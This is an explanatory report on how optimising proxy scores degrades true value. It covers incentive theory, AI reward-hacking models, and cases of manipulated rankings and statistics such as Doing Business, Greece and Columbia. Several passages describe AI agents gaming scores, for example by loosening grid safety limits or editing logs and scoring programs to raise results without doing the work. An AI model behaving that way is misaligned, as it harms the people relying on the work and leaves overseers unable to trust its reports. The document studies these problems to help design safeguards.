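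A less capable agent can benefit from the same kind of proxy. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent's capability by keeping it close to the best policies it could choose without any information. They prove that if the proxy may contain some information about the true reward, even a little, then with some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure the agent will on average do better than those uninformed policies. The proof requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and the uninformed policies must sometimes differ in true value, so that the proxy can help choose among them.

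Their electricity grid example shows why capability matters. A utility rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A weak agent would struggle to get any software change accepted, and a somewhat better one might fix faults that cause needless shutdowns. An agent with enough skill and access could loosen the safety limits, which would reduce the count much further but make a serious blackout more likely.

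The utility could revise the reward after seeing this. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating a proxy as the agent works, although their theorem on catastrophe assumes that the proxy stays fixed. Their result for limited agents shows that a useful level of pressure exists, but not how to find it. A level that was safe for one agent may also be too high for a more capable successor, even if the score hasn't changed.

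## How effort moves to what is scored

Using a score can lower the true value of an agent's work even if every measurement is exact. Time and computing power are limited, so an agent that puts more effort into scored work has less left for the rest. At the refund desk, a clerk who closes two more cases an hour has less time to explain each decision.

### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks for a principal, the person who wants the work done. Economists now call this problem multitasking (Prendergast, 1999). One of the paper's main examples is a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing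 in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

In the model, the teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point of measured performance, and adds effort to the tested skills until the next bit of effort costs as much as the bonus it earns. If the school can measure basic skills but not thinking skills, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. The denominator lowers the bonus if the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). The numerator subtracts the benefit lost when the bonus draws effort away from thinking skills.

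If the test is exact and each task has a benefit of 1, the best bonus is 1 when teaching one skill doesn't change how hard the other is to teach. The best bonus is 0.5 if C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, and 1.5 if C₁₂ is minus half of C₂₂, which means that teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach. How strongly to reward a task depends on the tasks that compete with it, so an exact measure of one task doesn't justify a large bonus on its own. The formula assumes that teachers put some effort into both tasks even without a bonus for thinking skills.

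The extreme case is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. The builder is willing to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split, so for a fixed wage will split them as the owner asks. Even the smallest bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend every hour on speed, because attention to detail earns nothing extra, so the best contract has no bonus. This depends on the builder not minding how the hours are split. A builder who took pride in careful work would need a larger bonus before giving it up.

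Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the work so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weaker ones. The shop could give routine payments to one agent and disputed cases to another.

The evidence in Holmstrom and Milgrom is mostly about which contracts firms choose. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus. These patterns fit the model, but they don't show how much effort moves when an employer starts to reward a measure.

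*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally fail to produce the ideal effort, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Their effectiveness depends on whether the agent's actions change the measure and the true value in the same way. As with causal Goodhart, a past correlation between the two doesn't establish this.

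Suppose an hour on task i adds vᵢ to the true value and mᵢ to the measure, and the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared hours. A clerk who receives a bonus of b per point of the measure spends b · mᵢ hours on task i. With the best b, the shop gets cos²θ of the ideal net value, where θ is the angle between the list of v's and the list of m's. If closing and explaining are equally valuable but only closing counts, the angle is 45° and the shop gets half. Braganza measures the information in a proxy by the cosine of such an angle, so a proxy with half the information would yield a quarter of the ideal net value here.

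### The cost of a partial score

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI agents. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort and spreads it over several qualities, each with diminishing returns. It behaves as if a point of quality i were worth

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ,

where wᵢ is what the quality is worth to the principal and rᵢ is its weight in the score, or zero if the score omits it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the pull of the score. At 0 the agent has the principal's priorities, and at 1 it would care only about the score. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

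Suppose a refund agent's work has two equally valuable qualities, quick resolution and clear explanation. Effort e on either one produces 2√e points, and the agent has 100 units of effort to divide between them. The score covers only resolution, with a weight of 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent treats a point of resolution as worth 1 and a point of explanation as worth 0.5. The next unit of effort on either quality adds about 1/√e points, so the agent has no reason to change its split when 1/√e₁ = 0.5/√e₂, where e₁ is the effort spent on resolution and e₂ the effort spent on explanation. It therefore spends four times as much effort on resolution as on explanation.

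| Pull of the score (λ) | Effort on resolution | Effort on explanation | Resolution | Explanation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 28.3 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 8.9 | 26.8 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 19.9 | 2.0 | 21.9 |

With λ at 0.5, the scored quality is 26% higher than with no pull, and the true value is 5% lower. At 0.9, the scored quality is 41% higher and the true value about 23% lower. For an agent that optimized only the score, the true value would be 29% lower. The loss starts small because, when effort is split almost evenly, a unit of it produces almost as much in either place.

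### Whether distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang prove that an agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation omits. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. Their paper is a preprint, and its result is narrower than this conclusion suggests.

The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same budget, not with an agent working without a score. If the score also makes the agent work harder, the shop may still gain. In the example, 11% more effort makes up for the loss when λ is 0.5, and 67% more when λ is 0.9.

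The model also assumes that each quality takes separate effort, but the same work often produces several. An agent that reads a complaint carefully may both resolve it faster and explain the decision better, so rewarding one can also improve the other. Wang and Huang accept that this overlap weakens the distortion, but argue that some remains unless every omitted quality is perfectly correlated with the scored ones.

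Another assumption is that λ stays the same whatever the score contains. But people may lose interest in explaining decisions once their employer pays them only for closing cases, which would make the loss larger than the model predicts. They may also ignore a score they consider silly, which would make the loss smaller.

The theorem concerns scores that leave out whole qualities, not all scores that consist of a single number. Wang and Huang argue that one overall mark gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves nearly all of quality uncontrolled, but in this model a composite score causes no distortion if it covers every quality and weights them as the principal does. For example, if the mark is the sum of resolution and explanation, an agent that cares only about the mark will still split its effort 50/50.

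The paper also predicts that a scored quality will get too little effort if its weight in the score is below its true worth. The example contradicts this. If the shop cuts the weight of resolution to 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the agent treats resolution as worth 0.9 and explanation as worth 0.5, so it still puts 76 of its 100 units into resolution. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how much the score favours it relative to the others.

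According to a second theorem, the problem grows as AI agents get more tools. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, such as whether the agent used it correctly, and each pair of tools can add another, such as whether the agent passed the right result from one to the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can evaluate five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe without limit.

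The fall in coverage follows from the theorem's assumptions, but the growing severity doesn't. With the same square-root returns, equal weights and λ at 0.5, the loss of true value is about 1% with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. The loss shrinks again because a score that covers only a tiny part of the work diverts little effort from the rest. It could keep growing if the few scored qualities gained weight as their share of the work shrank, but the theorem doesn't assume this. The theorem also counts every quality separately, although one check on whether the customer received the right amount can cover the combined effect of several tools.

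### When an omitted quality falls to its minimum

In the refund example, the agent can at worst ignore explanation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies agents that can also damage what the score leaves out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot receives a proxy score that depends on only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so lowering one always makes room for more of another.

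They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could improve the proxy by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a scored one.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, the true value starts at 17.6. As the service shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, the true value first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity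 and well-being reach zero.

Unlimited harm requires further conditions. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad. If so, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes the true value below any chosen level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The assumption that every attribute uses up resources is strong. A refund agent saves time by not explaining its decisions, but it saves nothing by insulting customers, so it has no reason to minimize politeness even if the score omits it. The theorem is therefore most relevant to qualities that take time, money or attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in their model, the robot can avoid the harm by leaving omitted attributes unchanged, or the person can avoid it by repeatedly revising which attributes to score.

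Adding every missing attribute to the score doesn't remove the danger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every attribute the person cares about but trade them off differently than the person does. Such a proxy never leads the agent to a dominated outcome, but it can lead to any undominated one, including whichever of these the person likes least.

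Their example is a restaurant agent that receives a budget for ingredients and learns to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Cheap ingredients allow more meals. A proxy can reward both attributes and still be highest when the agent makes as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely. The refund agent behaves similarly if it optimizes only a score that gives resolution ten times the weight of explanation. Although the score covers both qualities, the agent puts 99% of its effort into resolution and 1% into explanation, and loses about 23% of the true value.

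Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but don't show that designers are likely to produce them. The harm the worst proxy can do depends on the available outcomes. If even the least attractive undominated outcome is acceptable, wrong weights can't do much damage. They can lead to the worst possible outcome only if the set of options is unusual, with some outcome that neither dominates any other nor is dominated itself.

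### Hospitals and schools

We can't tell from these models whether targets do more good than harm, because people can respond by working harder as well as by redirecting their effort. The English hospital star ratings provide evidence of both. From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each National Health Service trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) between zero and three stars a year. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times. The government published the results, and managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

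Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, two specialists in public management, reviewed the scheme in 2006. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by mid-2004. But Bevan and Hood also described harm to work that the targets left out. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to evidence to a parliamentary committee, 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

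The fall in waiting times might have happened anyway, since the government was also spending more on health care. In a study published in 2010, Carol Propper and colleagues therefore compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no comparable system of ratings and sanctions. They found that the targets had reduced long waits in England relative to Scotland, without an apparent decline in other aspects of care.

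The two accounts are compatible. A comparison of national averages can miss serious harm to a small group of patients, and a case like Bristol's doesn't show how common such harm was. In the English case, many people also agreed that waits were too long, and a shorter wait is valuable in itself, so waiting time is closer to the true value than the number of closed cases is at the refund desk.

School tests allow a more direct check, because pupils may take one test with consequences for them or their school and another with few. In a 2005 study, the economist Brian Jacob examined a policy Chicago's public schools introduced in 1996–97. The district put schools with low reading scores on probation and required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics before moving up. Jacob compared the results with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large Midwestern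 cities.

Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply. But among younger pupils, the policy did not raise scores on a separate, low-stakes test run by the state of Illinois. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also shifted attention from science and social studies to the tested subjects, placed more pupils in special education and held some back early.

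The low-stakes test is also an imperfect measure of learning. It covered somewhat different material from the official test, and pupils may not try their best when little depends on the result. Jacob's comparison still shows that a large rise in the official score can greatly overstate what pupils have learned. The shop could run the same check by measuring its agents on a second set of cases that doesn't affect their ranking.

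### Competition for rank

How much effort moves to the scored task depends partly on what the other agents do. Suppose three vendors offer agents with the three values of λ in the table, and the shop ranks them by resolution alone. The agent with λ at 0.9 comes first with 19.9 points, the one at 0.5 second with 17.9, and the one at 0 last with 14.1. Ranking them by true value would reverse the order. To match the winner without neglecting explanation, the last vendor's agent would need a budget of 198 units instead of 100. Without that budget, the vendor has to copy its rivals or lose the contract. Governments were in a similar position when they aimed reforms at the indicators in the Doing Business ranking.

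*The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems* (Becker and Huselid, 1992) found that the gap between prizes in auto racing affected both drivers' performance and their safety. Both effects were strongest at larger gaps.

In Braganza's simulation, 100 agents compete on a proxy. Each benefits from serving the true goal and from ranking above a survival threshold, but effort reduces its utility. Falling short of the threshold hurts more than exceeding it by the same amount helps. How strongly the score motivates an agent therefore depends on the agent's distance from the threshold, whereas in Wang and Huang's model it is fixed. Agents near the threshold work hard to cross it, while those far below may give up.

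When the proxy and the goal were 45° apart, moderate competition worked best over the first 100 time steps. As competition increased, the agents' contribution to the goal rose until about 40% of them were losing at any time, while the proxy rose until about 60% were. Under stronger competition, agents whose practices served the goal were the most likely to become discouraged, even if talented. Some losing agents contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

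Over 10,000 time steps, the agents' practices moved towards the proxy at every level of competition. They stopped at about the same point each time, short of serving the proxy alone, and stronger competition only made them reach that point sooner. Where they stopped depended mainly on how much information the proxy contained and how much the agents cared about the goal. When Braganza let agents choose their own practices instead of inheriting them from earlier winners, they stayed about twice as far from serving the proxy alone.

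These numbers come from a model and depend on its settings, including the assumption that agents know what serves the goal and care about it. A software agent may not care about the goal unless its developers train it to behave as if it did. Without that motive, only the quality of the score would limit how far the agent's practices drift from the goal.

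## Altering the data or the rules behind a ranking

A clerk who rushes explanations to close more cases raises a score by working differently, but a score can also rise with no change in the work if someone edits a measurement or changes the formula. Officials at the World Bank did both while producing Doing Business, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm.

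*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal World Bank audit, describes how the Bank produced the ranking. Experts in each country answered questionnaires about an imaginary firm that followed every procedure. About 60 staff and consultants turned the answers into roughly 490,000 data points a year, which fed 41 indicators in ten topics, covering 190 economies. In the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads*, the economist Justin Sandefur writes that Bank staff debated and edited the answers with input from country representatives, so many of the data points depended partly on judgement.

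A country could move up the ranking if its government reformed what the index measured, or if someone altered the data or changed the method. A government could carry out reforms by itself, but changing the Bank's data or method required someone inside the Bank.

### How China kept its rank

In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to find out who changed the data, gave its findings to the Bank's board. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructed events from interviews, emails and office door-pass records.

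China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and from May 2017 its officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that the ranking didn't reflect their reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and China was an important member. In October the final draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but countries with similar scores had improved more. A manager approved the draft on 16 October and sent it to the printer.

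The next day, aides to Kim asked the team how China might rank higher. They had the team simulate adding data from Hong Kong, which the index ranked separately, in fifth place. This would have put China 70th. An aide then asked about adding Macao, but the team collected no data there.

On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive and second in command, took charge of the matter. She ruled out Hong Kong for political reasons. The index normally combined Beijing and Shanghai in a weighted average, and a member of the team suggested using only the better of the two cities on each measure. Georgieva asked for a simulation. A day later Shanta Devarajan, the senior director responsible for the report, told her this wouldn't work because it would also lift China's competitors. Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until January 2018, suggests in *Recent Timeline for the Doing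 Business Scandal* that the staff may have foreseen this and proposed the change as passive resistance.

Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was then advising Georgieva, worked with the team's managers on changing China's data instead. They looked for data points that were open to reasonable doubt and could be changed with the least damage elsewhere. The team had originally given a Chinese law on secured lending only some of the available points, and now gave it more. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which gave the team a justification, and no other country had the same law, so no other country's score would change. The managers also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the country returned to 78th place.

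### Why a small edit was worth seven places

A country gains one place for every competitor whose score lies between its old score and its new one. If about n countries per point have scores at that level, adding Δ points moves it up roughly nΔ places. The Bank later corrected the data for four countries, and Lokmat Times' *China's position in World Bank doing business report slumps by 7 places* (2020) reprints the results:

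| Country and edition | Published score | Corrected score | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 62 | 63 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 34 | 28 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 16 | 16 |

China rose seven places when its score increased by 0.8 points, while Saudi Arabia rose only one place from a 0.7-point increase because few countries had scores near its own.

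The overall score was the average of the ten topic scores. In the credit topic, a country could earn up to 20 points, 12 of them for legal rights, and the index scaled the total to 100. A single judgement that added one point for legal rights therefore raised the topic score by 5 and the overall score by 0.5, a difference of about four places in China's part of the ranking.

This is also a reason to take such differences less seriously. Another commentary published by the Center for Global Development points to the Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which include estimates of their error. For a country in the middle of the rankings, such as Ecuador, the margin of error covers 20 to 40 places. If Doing Business had published such ranges, readers would have had little reason to care whether China came 78th or 85th, and the Bank's managers would have had less reason to interfere.

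### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan

Each edition also listed the countries that had improved most. In August 2019 a draft of the 2020 list put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, who by then directed the department behind the report, told the team to get Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, he argued that the list wouldn't be credible while Jordan was going through economic and social unrest.

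He first sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were genuine. The employee reported that the data were correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. It gave the country 4 points for legal rights instead of 3 and reduced the recorded time firms needed to comply with its new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to raise its score slightly too. The edits moved Saudi Arabia up only one place in the main ranking, but they put it at the top of the list of most improved countries.

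Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index measured. Machen and colleagues considered this a likely motive, since first place would make the advice look effective. Djankov had also predicted large Saudi gains in a speech that January. He attributed the change to two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied asking for it.

Azerbaijan lost places in the ranking because Djankov believed its government had influenced the local experts who answered the questionnaires. The suspicion wasn't absurd, since a government that can influence respondents can alter the data before they reach the Bank. The team's check, the only one anyone had made, confirmed most of the reforms, but Djankov still told the team not to count changes in three topics. Without these edits, Azerbaijan would have been among the ten most improved countries.

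### The dispute over responsibility

Georgieva was managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time WilmerHale reported. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She later told IMF staff that she asks people to check data repeatedly but never to change them. Devarajan also disputed WilmerHale's account, writing that Georgieva's instruction had been to verify China's numbers and make sure the country got credit for its reforms. The IMF's board expressed full confidence in Georgieva that October. Kurtenbach (2021) reported in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the board concluded its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role.

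WilmerHale's evidence against her was a sequence of events: she took over the issue after the draft was final, asked for alternative calculations for one country, and met Devarajan to thank him for his "bit for multilateralism" after a calculation produced a higher rank. WilmerHale didn't claim that she told anyone to falsify data. Djankov said he had no role in revising the report and didn't remember the email in which he approved the changes. The investigators believed the staff over him because emails and door records supported their account. They found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes, although one of his aides said he wouldn't have raised the subject on his own initiative.

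The evidence that the edits were illegitimate is stronger. The department's own review in December 2020 found that neither the method nor any new information justified them. In the internal audit, nine of 15 team members said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so.

Machen and colleagues traced the altered figures to staff at the Bank, although some news reports claimed that the countries had submitted them. They stated that their findings don't imply misconduct by Chinese or other government officials, who often had a legitimate interest in their countries' rankings. A score can therefore be gamed without any wrongdoing by whoever benefits. China's officials had complained, and people at the Bank who wanted to please them altered the figures.

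The Bank ended the series on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation, and later started a successor, Business Ready.

### Changing the method

The proposal to add Hong Kong would have made China the only country with data from three cities. Most changes of method apply to every country, which makes it harder to target one, but Djankov did so with the indicator for protecting minority investors. A colleague had proposed a new way of scoring it, to be introduced in a later edition after consulting member countries. When Djankov learned that the change would lower Azerbaijan's score, he had the team introduce it within weeks. The Bank's management later called the new scoring technically sound and consistently applied. A new method can be an improvement even if the person who introduced it cared mainly about the result, so the motive can't be inferred from the method itself.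 It may be possible to infer it from the timing, especially if someone calculated the effect on the ranking first.

In January 2018 Romer had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that political motives might have affected the rankings, and apologised to Chile, whose rank had swung up and down. Within days he clarified that he had seen no sign of anyone manipulating the numbers, and he resigned soon afterwards.

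Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with a fixed method and a fixed set of countries. They found that the swings in Chile's ranking came from changes in the method, while its laws barely changed. Augusto López-Claros, who had run the index for part of this time, denied that the changes targeted Chile. In Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he accepted that the method explained some of the decline but noted that Chile had made only two reforms over four editions, while Mexico made eight and Colombia six. Recalculating rankings with a fixed method can show that a new method changed a country's position, but it can't show whether anyone intended that result.

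Under the same approach, most of India's celebrated rise came from the new methods. Devarajan replied on the World Bank's blog that India had carried out eight reforms in a single year and had earned its rank. Sandefur accepted that India had reformed, but pointed out in a further post for the Center for Global Development that its rank rose much less under a consistent method. An outside audit, the World Bank's *Doing Business External Audit 2018* (2018), suggested publishing a second ranking from indicators whose method had not changed much, which would have let readers separate the effect of reforms from that of the new methods.

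### Reforms aimed at the index

*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found in an experiment with professional investors that a country's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index affected how they saw its investment opportunities. Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Rwanda set up a unit that drafted yearly plans for reforms in the areas the index covered. At governments' request, the Bank prepared memos on which changes would raise their scores. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, examined ten of these memos and found useful advice, but warned that the advice rarely drew on anything besides the index and could miss a country's main problems.

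China's later rise shows how quickly a government could act on what the index measured. After the 2018 edition, officials in Beijing and Shanghai, the two Chinese cities it covered, planned reforms based on its indicators. A year later, the World Bank (2018) reported that starting a business took nine days and that an electricity connection was free. China reached 31st place in the 2020 edition.

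It is less clear how much these gains helped firms. Russia had risen to 28th overall by 2020, and from 182nd to 26th for construction permits, yet business surveys showed some obstacles getting worse. In another country, firms that had completed a streamlined permit procedure still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. Rwanda ranked fourth for access to credit, but in a 2019 survey only 12% of its firms had bank financing for investment. These comparisons are suggestive at best, since a country's growth depends on much besides its regulations. The evaluators' statistical analysis was also too sensitive to small changes to settle whether better indicators led to better outcomes.

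But many reforms were real, and some did good. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group searched more than 9,000 studies and found 103 on relevant reforms that met its standards for establishing cause and effect. Of these, 85% associated the reforms with some benefit. For example, easier customs procedures increased trade, and lower registration costs encouraged firms to enter the market. Journals' preference for positive results may inflate that percentage, and the studies often examined reforms that differed from those the index measured.

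Governments also made reforms that earned no points. In late 2019 China's government required all cities to adopt changes modelled on Beijing and Shanghai, according to the World Bank (2020), although the index measured only those two. India and Russia made their own regions compete on similar indicators. Among 38 country programmes with goals in this area, 74% mostly or fully achieved them, but only 45% showed an improvement in the indicators. A government that cared only about its rank would have skipped many of these reforms.

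### Greece's deficit

A fixed limit can create the same pressure as a ranking. Countries in the euro area are supposed to keep their annual government deficit below 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). National authorities calculate the figure and report it to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office.

In spring 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0% of GDP for 2008 and planned one of 3.7% for 2009. After an election that October, the government revised these figures to 7.7% and 12.5%. By November 2010 they had risen to 9.4% and 15.4%. The jump from 3.7% to 15.4% exaggerates the misreporting, since the first number was a plan and a recession followed. The 2008 figures are better evidence of misreporting because the year was already over when Greece first reported them. Even so, the 2008 revision doesn't measure falsification alone, because part of it came from counting loss-making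 public companies as part of the government.

In January 2010, the European Commission reported that Greece's statistics were produced with weak methods and were exposed to political pressure. The country's statistical service belonged to the finance ministry and depended on other parts of the government for its data. Eurostat could question the figures and publish reservations, as it had done before, but it had little power to inspect the underlying accounts. The European Union expanded Eurostat's powers later in 2010, and Greece made its statistical office independent.

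Debt offers a partial check on such figures. Over a year,

change in debt = deficit + other adjustments,

where the adjustments include purchases of financial assets, which raise debt without counting as a deficit. A government that hides spending among the adjustments can report a small deficit, but its debt still grows. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff reported in 2006 that European governments had made more use of such adjustments to lower their deficits once the fiscal rules applied. Not every adjustment is a trick, though. A government that borrows in order to build up its cash reserves adds to its debt in the same way.

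After the correction, Greek prosecutors charged Andreas Georgiou, who led the new statistical office, with inflating the 2009 deficit, although Eurostat had accepted his figures without reservation. The courts eventually cleared him of that charge but convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval.

### Growth figures and light at night

Many governments report economic growth figures that outsiders can't directly verify. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared such figures with satellite records of light at night. Growing economies tend to emit more light, and governments can't easily alter the satellite images.

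In simplified form, his model is

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + (β + γA) · ln(light),

where A measures how authoritarian a country is. The number in brackets is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1%. If light tracks the real economy equally well everywhere and all governments report honestly, γ should be zero. Martínez found it to be positive, so the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, true growth of 2% becomes reported growth of 2.7%, and after ten years the economy appears to have grown by about 31% instead of 22%.

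The result depends on light having the same relationship to true growth under every kind of government. Autocracies may grow through industries that emit little light, or may have less reliable statistics for innocent reasons. Martínez controlled for many such differences. He also found that the gap was larger in the parts of GDP that rely most on information from the government, and that it appeared only once countries had become too rich for a form of cheap development aid and so no longer had that reason to look poor. This pattern is hard to explain by honest error. But the older satellites he relied on were poor at measuring light in bright city centres and rural areas, and an average across countries can't establish that any particular government lied.

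Estimates of China's economic growth disagree. In a 2017 paper, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used night-time light to weight other economic indicators, and concluded that growth was probably no lower than the official rate and may have been higher.

Wei Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), using the country's own records. Local officials collected much of the data on output and also stood to gain from meeting growth targets. China's national statistical bureau knew that the local figures were too high and had been lowering them since the mid-2000s, by an average of about 5% of GDP. Chen and colleagues recalculated the output of industry and trade from value-added tax receipts, which are harder to falsify because the tax must actually be collected. They found that local exaggeration had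 grown after 2008 while the bureau's adjustment had not, so official figures overstated national growth by nearly two percentage points a year in the years to 2016.

Tax receipts are also an imperfect measure of production because they change with tax rates, exemptions and enforcement. China reformed its value-added tax during this period, so a slowdown in receipts can reflect either a tax cut or slower production. Chen and colleagues found similar results using other local indicators that officials had less reason to manipulate, so tax changes are less likely to be the whole explanation.

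### Columbia's class sizes

*U.S. News & World Report* relied heavily on figures supplied by universities to rank them. Columbia University tied for second in the ranking published in 2021. In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an analysis of the data behind that rank.

Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public directory and put the share between about 63% and 67%. Columbia had also claimed that all of its full-time faculty held the highest degree in their field, but he found dozens of exceptions. Columbia withheld its data from the next edition while it reviewed them, and in September 2022 it acknowledged that it had used outdated or incorrect methods. Its new figures were 57.1% for small classes and 95.3% for faculty degrees. These described a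 later year, so the difference from the old figures only approximates the error.

*U.S. News* then placed Columbia 18th. The 16-place drop can't be attributed entirely to the corrections, because the magazine used other sources and assumptions where Columbia had submitted nothing. The university's admission does not establish whether anyone meant to deceive. Either way, the favourable figures entered the ranking, and the mistake was found only because a professor checked a public class directory.

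### Who supplied, computed and checked each number

The cases differ in where a figure could go wrong and in who was able to notice:

| Number | Who supplied the data | Who computed it | Who checked it | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Business rank | Local experts | World Bank staff | The same staff and their managers | Complaints from staff |
| Greek deficit | Greek public bodies | Greek statistical service | Eurostat, with limited access | New Greek figures after an election |
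| Chinese local GDP | Firms and local officials | Local statistical offices | National statistical bureau | Comparison with tax receipts |
| Columbia's rank | Columbia | *U.S. News* | *U.S. News*, without a full audit | Comparison with a class directory |

Doing Business had the most elaborate checks. Three people were supposed to approve each entry, and a draft went to the whole Bank for comments. But those reviewers answered to the managers who wanted the changes. The software didn't enforce the three approvals, and eleven users could unlock data that had already passed review.

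One simple safeguard would be to have someone outside the team ask for the reason behind every late change. The auditors found that the team made 112 changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after the draft had circulated. Only nine lacked a sufficiently documented reason, and these were the same nine irregularities that employees later reported, so the check would have produced a short list to investigate. A written reason doesn't prove that a change was legitimate, since the staff had chosen China's data points because they could justify them. Machen and colleagues therefore also recommended regular audits by outsiders and keeping the rankings within the team until they were final, so that nobody could check how a country was doing and ask for another calculation.

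The refund desk needs similar protection. If the shop's agent marks its own cases as closed, it supplies the data that determine its rank. If it can also write to the log or the scoring program, as some AI agents have done, it can change the result without working on any cases. The shop can compare the success figure with its payment records and call a random sample of customers, provided the agent controls neither the records nor the choice of whom to call.

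## How leaderboards of AI agents are gamed

An AI model can climb a leaderboard without getting better at useful work. Its developer may have prepared it for the particular test, or the model may have cheated while taking it. The organisation that runs the leaderboard may also have changed the scoring. That last case isn't gaming, but a reader who sees only the new ranking can't distinguish it from the other two.

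### Training on the test

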